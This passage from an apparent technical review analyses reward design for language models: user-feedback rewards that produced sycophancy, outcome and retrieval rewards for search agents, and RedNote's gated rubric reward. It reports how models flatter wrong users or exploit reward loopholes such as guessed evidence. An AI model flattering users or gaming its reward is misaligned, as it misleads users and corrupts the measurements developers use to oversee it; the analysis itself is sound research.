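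An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of such a reward more clearly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's replies would receive a heart from the user. Only about 0.1% did. They combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, users gave hearts 9.7% more often when the heart reward had a weight of 0.1, and 28% more often when its weight was 0.3. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

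The replies also became more "positive and bubbly", and models optimized too strongly for the reward ended with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation. The reward model also sometimes penalized justified refusals.

Some tests mistake a warm tone for flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) had a language model rewrite people's comments on personal disputes in a more receptive style. It reports that the rewrites' sycophancy scores rose substantially, even though 98% of them kept the original verdict. Meta's bubbly replies alone are therefore weak evidence of sycophancy.

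Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, avoid this confusion by counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They also tested the common explanation that people reward flattery. In three sets of human preferences, they subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

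| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public voting site | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favored answers that agreed with people who were wrong about a moral or personal matter, so the risk depends on who gives the feedback and what the developer asks them. These datasets contain comparisons between answers, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the results do not rule out OpenAI's explanation.

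Personalization can make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't, even without a new reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite undue agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person also increased it, while a long neutral text reduced it slightly. The effect could grow if a developer then rewards the model for pleasing the person in the profile.

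The evidence on compulsive use is weaker. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that sycophancy increased users' trust. Greater trust may lead to heavier use. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who used chatbots for emotional support described a chatbot as a "yes-man", and some felt drawn to it even though they recognized the flattery. These accounts make compulsive use a plausible risk, but they do not show how common it is or whether the training reward caused it.

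### Long-term measures, explicit feedback and constraints

One response is to reward longer-term results. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the case, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it reports no results. At Meta, new users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, since people who like a chatbot will probably both give more hearts and keep using it. Han and colleagues warn that return visits are hard to predict from individual replies. Return visits also don't distinguish satisfied users from those who cannot stop. Developers could survey users some weeks later on whether their time was well spent, though few would answer.

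Explicit feedback is not enough either. Ai and colleagues define it to include thumbs-up ratings and hearts, although Han and colleagues call hearts implicit. A single rating mixes accuracy, tone and agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) separates them by measuring users' opinions of a model as well as changes in their views and the quality of their finished writing. Developers could use similar measures to check a reward based on ratings.

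Constraints can limit the damage from a flawed reward, but adding a safety reward is a weak constraint. Meta applied its safety reward to a separate set of adversarial prompts and its heart reward to everyday prompts, so the KL penalty was the main restraint on the heart reward. A stricter approach is to set a fixed limit, such as rejecting any model whose rate of inappropriate agreement exceeds a threshold, no matter how many hearts it receives. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over behavior problems even when live tests look good, and is adding sycophancy tests to its review. Fixed limits cover only the failures that someone has thought to measure.

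## Rewards for models that search in several steps

A click or a rating applies to one output that a user saw, but a search agent makes many decisions before it shows the user anything. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* lists these decisions as when to search, how to word the query and how to use the results. The agent usually gets one reward for all of them, based on the final answer. As with a single NDCG score for a whole list, the reward does not show which decision caused a bad answer.

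### From a question to an answer

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes a rollout by a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on a reward for its answers. The model was asked where an American historian who studies history and visual media has been a professor since 1966.

1. The model searches with keywords from the question. The retriever returns passages about other scholars.
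2. The model adds "institution" to the query and again gets only other scholars.
3. It drops "American" and adds "who". The results now include a passage that identifies Robert A. Rosenstone and names the California Institute of Technology.
4. The model answers correctly.

In training, the update covers the model's reasoning, queries and answer. It skips the retrieved passages, because the model did not write them.

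Search-R1, a 2025 method that later studies often use as a baseline, rewards only the final answer. The reward is 1 or 0, as with exact match in recommendation, but a program first normalizes the answer, for example by lowercasing it and removing punctuation, and accepts a match with any reference answer. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer earns only 0.25 if the output contains too many answer tags, which presumably discourages the model from giving several guesses.

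If the correct answer is "California Institute of Technology", an exact-match reward gives "Caltech" nothing unless the list of reference answers includes it. Some methods instead use F1, which balances the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference against the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1 can be too generous to wrong answers. "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" scores 0.75 because it shares three of its four words with the correct answer.

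### Which search earned the reward

Huang and colleagues also reward searches that find evidence. They break each question into steps and record which passages support each step. The Rosenstone question, for example, has two steps, identifying him and finding his institution. Coverage is the share of steps whose passages the model has retrieved, and a search earns credit only if it raises coverage.

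Suppose the model makes four attempts at this question, each with three searches. Attempt A is the published one, and the others are invented. The last two columns give the GRPO advantage of each search.

| Attempt | Coverage gained by each search | Answer | Exact match only | With retrieval credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.5 | Right | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71, 0.71, 1.87 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Wrong | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | −0.13, −0.13, −1.29 |
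| C | 0, 0, 0 | Right, from memory | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | Wrong | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | −1.29, −1.29, −1.29 |

With exact match alone, training makes B's queries less probable although they found all the evidence, and C's more probable although they found none. The retrieval credit compares the coverage gained by the first search in each attempt, then by the second, and so on. It standardizes these gains as GRPO does and adds half the result to the advantage. B's first two queries now lose almost nothing, and A's third query gains more than the two that failed. C's useless queries still benefit from the lucky answer, though less than before. (The actual method also scales the credit by the length of the search call.)

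A simpler option adds a quarter of the final coverage to the reward for the whole attempt. The advantages are then 1.11, −0.72, 0.85 and −1.24. This raises B's advantage slightly, but all three of A's queries still get the same advantage.

Attempts like C are common. Zhao and colleagues checked 9,000 training questions and found that for 3,321 of them, the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many studies search lacked a document the question depends on. A model being trained with Search-R1's reward still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. On 866 of those, some attempts were right and others wrong, so GRPO rewarded whatever searches preceded the right answers. Some of the right answers may have come from other passages rather than from memory, because the check covered only the documents that the datasets list as support.

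Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents. Search-R1's average exact match on five test sets rose from 43.7% to 49.5%. Both tests used the same completed collection. Three other training methods gained between 2.1 and 5.4 points. The team says this effect is larger than the differences between methods, but that is true only for some methods, since the best and worst were 4.9 points apart.

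When the team instead removed the affected questions from training, Search-R1 scored about 46% with either collection. Removing these misleading questions raised the score by about 2 points, and making them answerable raised it by over 3 more points, probably because the model then had more useful examples.

Rewarding only answers can also leave a model with poor search habits. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained models with an exact-match reward and looked for rollouts that skipped searching, repeated a query or contained an invalid one. With a 3-billion-parameter model, 23% of rollouts had at least one of these faults. Those rollouts produced correct answers 20% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. Harder questions probably explain part of this gap, because a model is more likely to repeat a query when its first search fails.

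### Coverage of the answer by retrieved passages

Recording the evidence for every step of a question takes work. A cheaper reward checks whether the retrieved passages contain the reference answer, so it needs no relevance labels, unlike the NDCG rewards for a single rewritten query. Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, use such a reward for questions that depend on earlier turns of a conversation. They call it information gain:

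$$R = R_{answer} + 0.5\,(R_{IG} + R_{action}), \qquad R_{IG} = \max_{q}\, S(P_q, a^*)$$

Here $P_q$ is the set of passages retrieved for query $q$, and $a^*$ is the reference answer. For short answers, $S$ is 1 if the passages contain the answer and 0 otherwise. For long answers, $S$ is the F1 overlap between the passages and the reference answer. $R_{action}$ rewards the model for asking a clarifying question or declining to answer when it should.

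The information gain reward encourages queries that retrieve passages containing the answer, even if the model then answers incorrectly. The model cannot edit the passages, which limits reward hacking, but it can keep searching. Extra searches never lower the reward because the formula uses the score of the best query. A passage can also contain the answer by accident, especially if the answer is a common word or a number.

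The table compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without the information gain reward. TopiOCQA has short answers, and another language model judged the answers on the other datasets.

| Measure | TopiOCQA | INSCIT | QReCC | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@3, without | 26.7 | 23.5 | 37.0 | 32.6 |
| NDCG@3, with | 29.4 | 30.8 | 39.3 | 34.9 |
| Answer F1, without | 37.8 | 17.6 | 11.2 | 14.8 |
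| Answer F1, with | 40.3 | 30.1 | 27.4 | 28.9 |
| Judge's score, without | – | 54.8 | 60.7 | 44.7 |
| Judge's score, with | – | 58.5 | 63.6 | 46.8 |

Retrieval improved on all four datasets. The gains in answer F1 are much larger but harder to interpret. On QReCC, F1 more than doubled while the judge's score rose by only 2.9 points. Search-R1's F1 there was only 8.6, but its judge's score was 60.3, so its low F1 probably reflects brief answers more than wrong ones. Mo and colleagues conclude that their reward trains the model to use what it retrieves. That is possible, but the reward depends only on the passages, so any such effect would be indirect.

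### Evidence that the model marks as useful

Retrieved passages contain a lot of irrelevant text. In *SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes down the useful evidence after each search, inside special tags, before it continues to reason. If the format is valid, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{F1} + 0.1 & \text{if F1} > 0 \text{ and the model searched} \\ \text{F1} & \text{if F1} > 0 \text{ and it did not search} \\ 0.2 & \text{if F1} = 0 \text{ and the marked evidence contains the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

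A format error costs 0.5 or 1. The 0.2 gives partial credit to a model that found the answer but did not give it.

The model writes the evidence itself, and the reward does not depend on whether the retrieved passages support it, so a model could list guesses from memory inside the tags. The low weight discourages this when another attempt at the same question is right, but when all the attempts are wrong, GRPO gives a reward of 0.2 as much weight as a reward of 1. The F1 part also has a weakness, because a model that searches and then answers "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" receives 0.85, while one that marks the correct institution as evidence but gives an answer with no matching words receives 0.2.

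SIGHT also changes how the model samples its attempts. It starts a new branch after results that make the correct answer more likely, and adds a hint to reconsider after results that do not. It leaves these hints out of the update.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, SIGHT averaged 37.3% exact match on seven test sets, compared with 32.4% for Search-R1, and used 1.7 searches per question instead of 2.2. The evidence reward explains little of this gain, since the score was 36.5% without that reward and 36.9% without any marked evidence.

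### Training search before answering

A model that has to learn to search and to answer at the same time may learn neither well. Wang, Wei and colleagues therefore split training into two stages in a method called DeSA. The reward in the first stage is

$$R_{recall} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the retrieved text contains a reference answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wang, Wei and colleagues use a recall reward in the first stage and exact match in the second. The recall reward is nearly the same as Mo and colleagues' check for short answers, but the final answer does not count at all during the first stage. The model raised its reward by searching more while neglecting its answers, so exact match peaked after about 50 training steps and then collapsed, while recall kept rising. Wang, Wei and colleagues switch to the second stage just before the collapse. When they switched later,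 the model took much longer to recover.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Average exact match, seven test sets |
|---|---|
| Exact match only (Search-R1) | 33.6% |
| Half recall and half exact match, one stage | 35.0% |
| Recall first, then exact match (DeSA) | 36.3% |

About half of the gain comes from rewarding recall, and the rest from separating the stages. However, more than half of DeSA's average gain over Search-R1 comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions on which DeSA scored 11.5 points higher. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DeSA scored 41.8% and Search-R1 39.6%.

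The second stage also improved searching. The share of rollouts with faulty searches fell from 14.6% after the recall stage to 7.0% after the exact-match stage, and recall rose slightly, from 62.6% to 64.5%. So rewarding answers can also improve how a model searches, at least if it already searches reasonably well.

### Comparing methods under the same conditions

Most of these gains come from studies that also changed something else. Zhao and colleagues trained four methods with the same code, the same 9,000 questions, the completed collection and at most four rounds of searching. Search-R1 was the only one with no reward or comparison for individual steps. The others assign credit as follows:

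- GiGPO finds attempts that reached a similar point and compares what they did next. It also reduces the reward for steps further from the end.
- Tree-GRPO branches several continuations from the same point and compares their final rewards.
- IGPO rewards each search for making the correct answer more probable. If the model's probability for the answer rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is $\log 0.4 - \log 0.1 = 1.39$.

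The table gives the average exact match on five test sets. "Native" is the search-call format the model learned before this training, and "tags" is a simpler format described in the prompt.

| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
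| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

Search-R1, which uses the outcome reward alone, was best in three of the five settings. One of its two losses, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tags, is doubtful because it came third at a batch size of 32 but first at 64 and 128. The format mattered more than most choices of reward, since switching from tags to the native format raised Search-R1's score with Qwen3-8B by 7 points.

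IGPO did well with Qwen3-8B but badly with the weaker models. Its reward depends on the model's own estimate of the answer's probability, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that weaker models' estimates are too inaccurate for the reward to be useful.

To see how the methods changed searching itself, the team took rollouts from the trained Qwen3-8B models and had the untrained model write its own query at each point:

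| | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per question | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Supporting documents found, trained | 37% | 50% | 43% | 40% |
| Supporting documents found, untrained | 42% | 40% | 44% | 43% |
| Results already seen, trained | 4% | 10% | 40% | 27% |
| Results already seen, untrained | 8% | 8% | 36% | 9% |

Only GiGPO clearly improved the queries. The model trained with it also searched the least, probably because GiGPO reduces the reward for early steps, which favors short rollouts. Search-R1's queries returned fewer supporting documents than the untrained model's, but also fewer repeated results. IGPO rewards every search that raises the model's confidence, and it produced long rollouts with many repeated results.

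### Credit for the search that found the evidence

Huang and colleagues reached a more favorable result for intermediate rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B on 14,000 questions that they had generated with a record of the supporting passages, and tested it on 3,197 questions from seven benchmarks. Every version had the same F1 reward for answers. They compared three signals for retrieval, each added either to the reward for the whole rollout or to the search that earned it:

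| Signal | Average F1, credit to the whole rollout | Average F1, credit to the search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | – |
| Retrieved text contains the answer | 52.7 | 53.5 |
| Coverage | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Coverage, with earlier steps required | 52.8 | 53.0 |

All six versions beat the outcome reward alone. The requirement in the last row matters when a search finds facts out of order. For example, one question was about the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. A single search found the king and a passage with the dynasty, but not the passage identifying his father. Plain coverage counts two of the three steps, while the stricter signal counts only one until the model finds the missing passage.

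The 1.4-point difference between the two coverage signals in the right-hand column may be partly due to chance. The signals differed at any point in only 4% of a sample of 7,680 training rollouts.

There is stronger evidence that crediting the right search helps. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the credits between attempts at the same question, the score fell from 54.3 to 52.2 with the coverage signal and from 53.5 to 50.4 with the signal for text containing the answer. The second result was below that of the model with no retrieval reward. Crediting the wrong query for good evidence can therefore be worse than giving no intermediate reward.

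Using coverage credit only in groups whose attempts earned different answer scores gave 54.0. Using it only in groups whose attempts all earned the same answer score gave 52.1, even though GRPO has no other signal in those groups. Attempts that tie on the answer often tie on retrieval too. In a sample from early training, the stricter coverage signal differed within only 63 of the 332 groups with tied answer scores.

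Coverage credit added 4.8 points on multi-hop questions, which need several pieces of evidence, and 1.2 points on single-hop questions. On 1,200 separate questions, it raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0% with almost the same number of searches. At equal coverage, the model answered about as well as before, so it had become better at finding evidence but not at using it.

The two comparisons are consistent if an intermediate reward has to add information to help. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO only redistribute the reward for the answer, and IGPO relies on the model's own probabilities. Huang and colleagues' signals come from the retrieved text, and their best signal also uses records of which passages support each step. The outcome reward may be enough for single-hop questions or where such records do not exist. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and questions.

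Like rewards for a single rewritten query, these signals may teach a model wording that suits one retriever. The first and third queries about Rosenstone differ by only a few words, yet only the third earns credit. This study and those of Mo, Zhong, Wang and their colleagues all used E5 as the retriever. Huang and colleagues leave tests with other retrievers to future work.

### The cost of another search

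Each search takes time and may cost money, so a developer might subtract a small penalty from the reward for each one. With a penalty of 0.05 and an exact-match reward, another search is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. But GRPO distorts this calculation. If four attempts are all wrong after one, two, three and four searches, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, regardless of the size of the penalty. Training then favors giving up early on the questions that need more searching. Applying the penalty only when the answer is right would avoid this, although it would still favor answers from memory.

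Adding only a penalty for wasteful searches to DeSA lowered average exact match from 36.3% to 34.7%. The penalty subtracted 0.2 from the first-stage reward for rollouts with repeated or invalid queries. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that it made searching more stable but seemed to hold back recall. A model that learns to avoid the penalty may also avoid useful attempts to search again.

SIGHT's bonus of 0.1 instead makes one search worthwhile even when the model knows the answer. The bonus does not grow with more searches, so it does not encourage further ones. With the 7-billion-parameter model, SIGHT averaged 1.1 searches on single-hop questions, so the model rarely searched twice and probably seldom skipped searching.

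The simplest control is a fixed limit on the number of rounds. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with Search-R1 and Qwen3-8B, a model trained with a limit of four rounds reached an exact match of 49.5%, and raising the limit to 32 at test time made no difference. Training with a limit of 32 gave only 43.3%. Setting the limit too low at test time can do more damage. A model trained with eight rounds scored 44.3% when it could use all eight and 21.0% when it could use only four.

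### Questions with short answers

These results may be weak evidence about longer research tasks. Zhao and colleagues note that a model can answer nearly all of their multi-hop questions within eight searches, so their benchmarks cannot show much benefit from searching further. They also used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, because a web search service would have cost too much for about 100 training runs. A fixed encyclopedia has few of the contradictions, outdated pages and misleading sites that an agent finds on the web.

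Some benchmarks also test memory as much as search. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO but without any search tool answered 52.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 59.0% for SIGHT. On PopQA, the scores were 20.3% and 43.2%, so PopQA is a much better test of whether a search reward works.

Exact match works only when a question has a short, agreed answer. A comparison of two treatments or a summary of a dispute needs a reward that can score longer text. Exact match also gives "I could not find this" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model always does at least as well by guessing. Mo and colleagues' action reward is meant to correct this. It raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification from 4% to 83%, but the model still declined to answer only 12% of the questions that had no answer.

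## Rewards for written answers based on search results

A person or model judging a long written answer needs to see more than the answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from RedNote, a Chinese social platform with an AI search feature. In January 2026, a user asked when they could hear a new song for free. The retrieved pages announced a radio premiere on August 27, 2025, so the model told the user to tune in on that date, which had already passed.

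A judge would have needed the retrieved pages to check the premiere date. Because the answer matched those pages, the judge would also have needed to know what the user wanted and when they asked to see that the answer was useless. Earlier turns of the session matter too, because a question such as "how much is a ticket?" depends on them and a new answer can contradict an old one. Wu and colleagues therefore score each answer against the query, the session history and the retrieved evidence together.

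### A preference model built from principles

An earlier reward for long answers took account of the query and the evidence, but not the session. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, objected that ordinary reward models learn which answer people preferred without learning why. They wrote down principles for a good answer, then built pairs in which one answer follows a principle better than the other:

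| Principle | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | One with more votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange | One with fewer votes |
| Relevance | Any answer to the question | A popular answer to a related question |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer with search results | ChatGPT's answer without them |
| Truthfulness | ChatGPT's answer, with or without search results | The answer with search results, after a model has made its claims false but believable |
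| Relevant evidence | An answer based on relevant passages | An answer based on irrelevant passages |
| Thoroughness | A combination of the two answers with the most votes | An answer with fewer votes than either |

The preference model, which has 220 million parameters, reads a question and an answer, and optionally the evidence, and outputs a score $f$. Training minimizes

$$\max\left(0,\; \lambda - [f(x^+) - f(x^-)]\right)$$

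where $x^+$ contains the preferred answer and $x^-$ the rejected one. The loss is zero once the preferred answer leads by the margin $\lambda$. For answers written by people, the margin is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between their votes, so an answer with 100 votes should score at least 1 higher than an answer with 10. For generated answers it is 0.25. Annotators checked each kind of pair, and the team dropped those in which people chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time.

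On pairs of answers to 500 difficult research questions, the model agreed with the majority of annotators 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 called 8.9% of the pairs a tie. If Rosset and colleagues counted these ties as disagreements, counting half of them as agreements instead would raise GPT-4's score to about 70%. The model's advantage over one trained only on votes is clearer. The vote-trained model agreed with the annotators 38.3% of the time, worse than chance, and gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people liked.

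Another test measured whether reading the search results helped the model prefer an answer written with them to one written without them. The model succeeded 53.4% of the time when it read only the question and the answers, and 79.0% when it also read the search results. A version with 7 billion parameters did not benefit, scoring 74.3% without the search results and 72.1% with them, so giving a judge the evidence doesn't guarantee that it will use it.

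Rosset and colleagues did not train a language model with this reward. They list its limits, including that it cannot score a conversation and that its single score does not show which principle an answer violated.

### Requirements and goals in SearchLLM

Wu and colleagues, who work at RedNote's owner Xiaohongshu and at Chinese universities, score each principle separately. They call their system, SearchLLM, the first language model for open-ended generative search, although Bing and Google had already added written answers to their search engines. One model plans how to meet the user's need, selects evidence from the retrieved material and writes the answer. The reward covers both the plan and the answer, using 20 criteria in two layers:

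| Layer | Group | What the criteria cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom line | Grounding | False claims in the first sentence, false claims anywhere, conflicts with outside knowledge, refusal when there is no evidence |
| Bottom line | Basic quality | Internal contradictions, gibberish, repetition or contradiction between turns |
| Bottom line | Format | Required structure, acceptable length |
| Behavior | Robustness | Fit with the question, quality of the plan, and five checks on the choice of evidence |
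| Behavior | Richness | Variety of claims |
| Behavior | Usability | Staying on topic, giving the main answer first, avoiding redundancy |

The bottom-line criteria are meant as requirements. Once an answer meets them, the behavioral criteria are goals to balance. In one published example, about a succulent with bumps on its leaves, the model before this training correctly named the disease but called it bacterial instead of fungal and recommended antibiotics, which do not work on fungi. This answer should not earn a high reward, however clear or well organized it is.

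Wu and colleagues also say the bottom line guarantees safety, but none of its nine criteria specifically covers harmful content. An accurate, well-formatted answer to a dangerous question could meet all nine. The separate human audits of the live system do count safety risks.

### Calibrating the judges

Simple programs check the format and length. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model, judges the other 18 criteria. Wu and colleagues calibrated it with 40,000 examples from RedNote's search logs, including many past failures. Experts marked whether an answer met each objective requirement and compared pairs of answers on the subjective criteria.

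Two groups of annotators checked the judges. The blind group saw only the query and the answer; the assisted group also saw the judge's reasoning and the cited evidence. If an answer gives the wrong opening time for a museum, a blind annotator may accept it because it sounds plausible, while an assisted annotator can find the right time in the evidence. But if the judge misread the page, its explanation may lead the assisted annotator to accept the mistake. When the groups disagreed, senior experts decided the case and clarified the guidelines. The company adopted a new version of a judge only after it had done at least as well as the old one on a fixed test set and then run alongside the live system.

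The comparison below includes two other automatic judges. The generative reward model writes its reasoning before scoring an answer, and the rubric model first writes a list of criteria for each query. Accuracy is the percentage of cases in which a judge agreed with the experts. AUC here is the percentage of pairs in which the experts' preferred answer got the higher score, with ties counted as half.

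| Test | Generative reward model | Rubric model | SearchLLM's judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in the first sentence, accuracy | 49.34 | 69.05 | 92.85 |
| False claims anywhere, accuracy | 52.93 | 66.84 | 91.88 |
| Conflicts with outside knowledge, accuracy | 84.19 | 84.19 | 85.77 |
| Overall preference, AUC | 70.90 | 72.13 | 86.48 |

The advantage is largest for false claims. It nearly disappears for outside knowledge, where calibration may help less because the judge either has the fact or lacks it. Across all 2,800 pairs, the judges still ordered more than one in eight differently from the experts. The experts followed the company's standards, so the scores do not show how well the judges would match another group of searchers.

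### A gate that weakens with more criteria

If a reward simply adds up 20 scores, a model can make up for a false claim by writing a richer or better organized answer. Wu and colleagues instead multiply a bottom-line factor $B$ by a behavioral score $U$:

$$R = B\,U, \qquad B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m}, \qquad U = \frac{\sum_j w_j s'_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on one of the $m$ bottom-line criteria, $s'_j$ is the score on a behavioral criterion, and $w_j$ is a weight that experts set. All scores lie between 0 and 1. The factor $B$ is a geometric mean, which falls much further than an ordinary average when one score is very low. The constant $\delta$, set to 0.01, keeps a single zero from reducing the whole reward to zero. Without it, all answers with at least one complete failure would tie, and GRPO could not learn which of them was better.

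If an answer fails one criterion completely and meets all the others perfectly, $B$ is $(0.01/1.01)^{1/m}$. The penalty therefore depends on how many criteria there are:

| Bottom-line criteria | Factor $B$ after one complete failure | Reward if $U$ is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Wu and colleagues do not state $m$, but they list nine bottom-line criteria. Suppose one answer about the plant is accurate but dull, with a $U$ of 0.50, so its reward is 0.50. Another includes an invented treatment and fails one criterion, but has a $U$ of 0.90. Its reward is 0.19 if there are three criteria, but 0.54 if there are nine, which is higher than the accurate answer's reward.

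Such a large difference in $U$ between answers to the same question is probably rare, and a serious false claim would often fail more than one criterion. Two complete failures out of nine lower the factor to 0.36. The gate is also much harsher than a plain average of all 20 criteria, under which one complete failure would lower an otherwise perfect score only to 0.95. But each new requirement, even a minor one about formatting, reduces the penalty for a false claim.

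Removing the root $1/m$ would fix this, but nine scores of 0.9 would then give a factor of 0.39, so an answer with only small faults would lose most of its reward. Using the lowest bottom-line score as the factor would avoid both problems, but improving any other bottom-line score would then not increase the reward.

The gate is also sensitive to small errors by the judges. With nine criteria, if a judge scores a bad answer 0.1 instead of 0, the factor rises from 0.60 to 0.78, which removes almost half of the penalty.

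The gate also has no effect when all the answers to a query fail in the same way. If all 16 sampled answers fail one criterion completely and meet the others, they share the same $B$, which cancels out of GRPO's advantages. Training then favors the answer with the highest $U$.

### A reward that grades its own training

Wu and colleagues compared six versions of the model, all based on the same SFT model. Rejection sampling generates several answers and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones. The three GRPO versions each get their reward from a different source: the generative reward model, a weighted sum of SearchLLM's scores, or the gate. The table gives the average score for each group of criteria.

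| Criteria | SFT | Rejection sampling | DPO | GRPO, generative reward | GRPO, weighted sum | GRPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.9167 | 0.9720 | 0.9540 | 0.9630 | 0.9636 | 0.9959 |
| Evidence | 0.5809 | 0.5880 | 0.6120 | 0.5980 | 0.5861 | 0.7089 |
| Basic quality | 0.9675 | 0.9930 | 0.9885 | 0.9870 | 0.9906 | 0.9875 |
| Grounding | 0.9176 | 0.9260 | 0.9510 | 0.9340 | 0.9714 | 0.9836 |
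| Format | 0.9697 | 0.9890 | 0.9745 | 0.9670 | 0.9730 | 0.9925 |
| Richness | 0.9222 | 0.9600 | 0.9690 | 0.9840 | 0.9738 | 0.9832 |
| Usability | 0.7939 | 0.8950 | 0.8610 | 0.8450 | 0.8604 | 0.9099 |

The gated version scores best in five of the seven groups, but the judges that gave these scores also supplied its training reward. Any habit that the judges wrongly score highly therefore raises both the reward and the scores. The version trained on the generative reward model is at a particular disadvantage because its reward came from a different judge.

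The comparison between the weighted sum and the gate is fairer because both versions trained on the same judges' scores. The weighted-sum version beat SFT in all three bottom-line groups, so the final averages do not support Wu and colleagues' claim that it improved behavior at the expense of the bottom line. It also beat the gated version on basic quality, by 0.9906 to 0.9875, while the gated version did better on grounding and format. The gated version's largest advantage over the weighted sum was in the use of evidence, which belongs to the behavioral layer and which the gate does not protect directly.

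The training curves are better evidence for the gate, although their scores also come from the same judges. According to Wu and colleagues, the gated version first reached stable bottom-line scores and then improved in richness, while the weighted-sum version sometimes gave up bottom-line quality for small gains in behavior.

As a check from outside the reward, experts compared answers to 1,000 queries without knowing which model had written them, and they preferred the gated version more often than the baselines. They considered factual consistency, safety, richness, conciseness and logic, which largely match the reward's criteria. This suggests that the judges' scores reflect qualities people can recognize, but the comparison would not reveal a quality that both the reward and the experts' guidelines omit.

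### The RedNote live test

The company also tested the gated version on live traffic, with 10% going to each experimental group. Compared with the SFT model, the "valid consumption" rate rose by 1.03% and the rate of repeated searches fell by 2.81%. These are relative changes, so a repeated-search rate of 20%, for example, would fall to about 19.4%. Wu and colleagues report that the changes were statistically significant and that severe failures remained rare in daily human audits.

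Valid consumption means a user stayed on the answer for more than five seconds. This is a weak sign of usefulness, and it can conflict with the goal of giving the main answer first. Someone who asks which gate to use at a park may find the answer in three seconds and leave satisfied, but this visit would not count as valid consumption. A drop in repeated searches is more encouraging, although users who give up also stop searching.

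The test compares the complete training method with SFT, so it cannot isolate the effect of the gate. A live comparison with the weighted-sum version would have done so. Xiaohongshu also ran the test on its own product and chose the measures. The live gains make it likely that the training helped RedNote, but they provide little evidence about the gate's value elsewhere.

### Rewards for citations

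SearchLLM's criteria cover false claims, but none specifically checks whether a cited page supports the claim beside the citation. Readers depend on that support to verify an answer. As a baseline, *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used a citation reward equal to the share of the necessary documents that the answer cites anywhere, so a model can earn the full reward by citing every document it receives.

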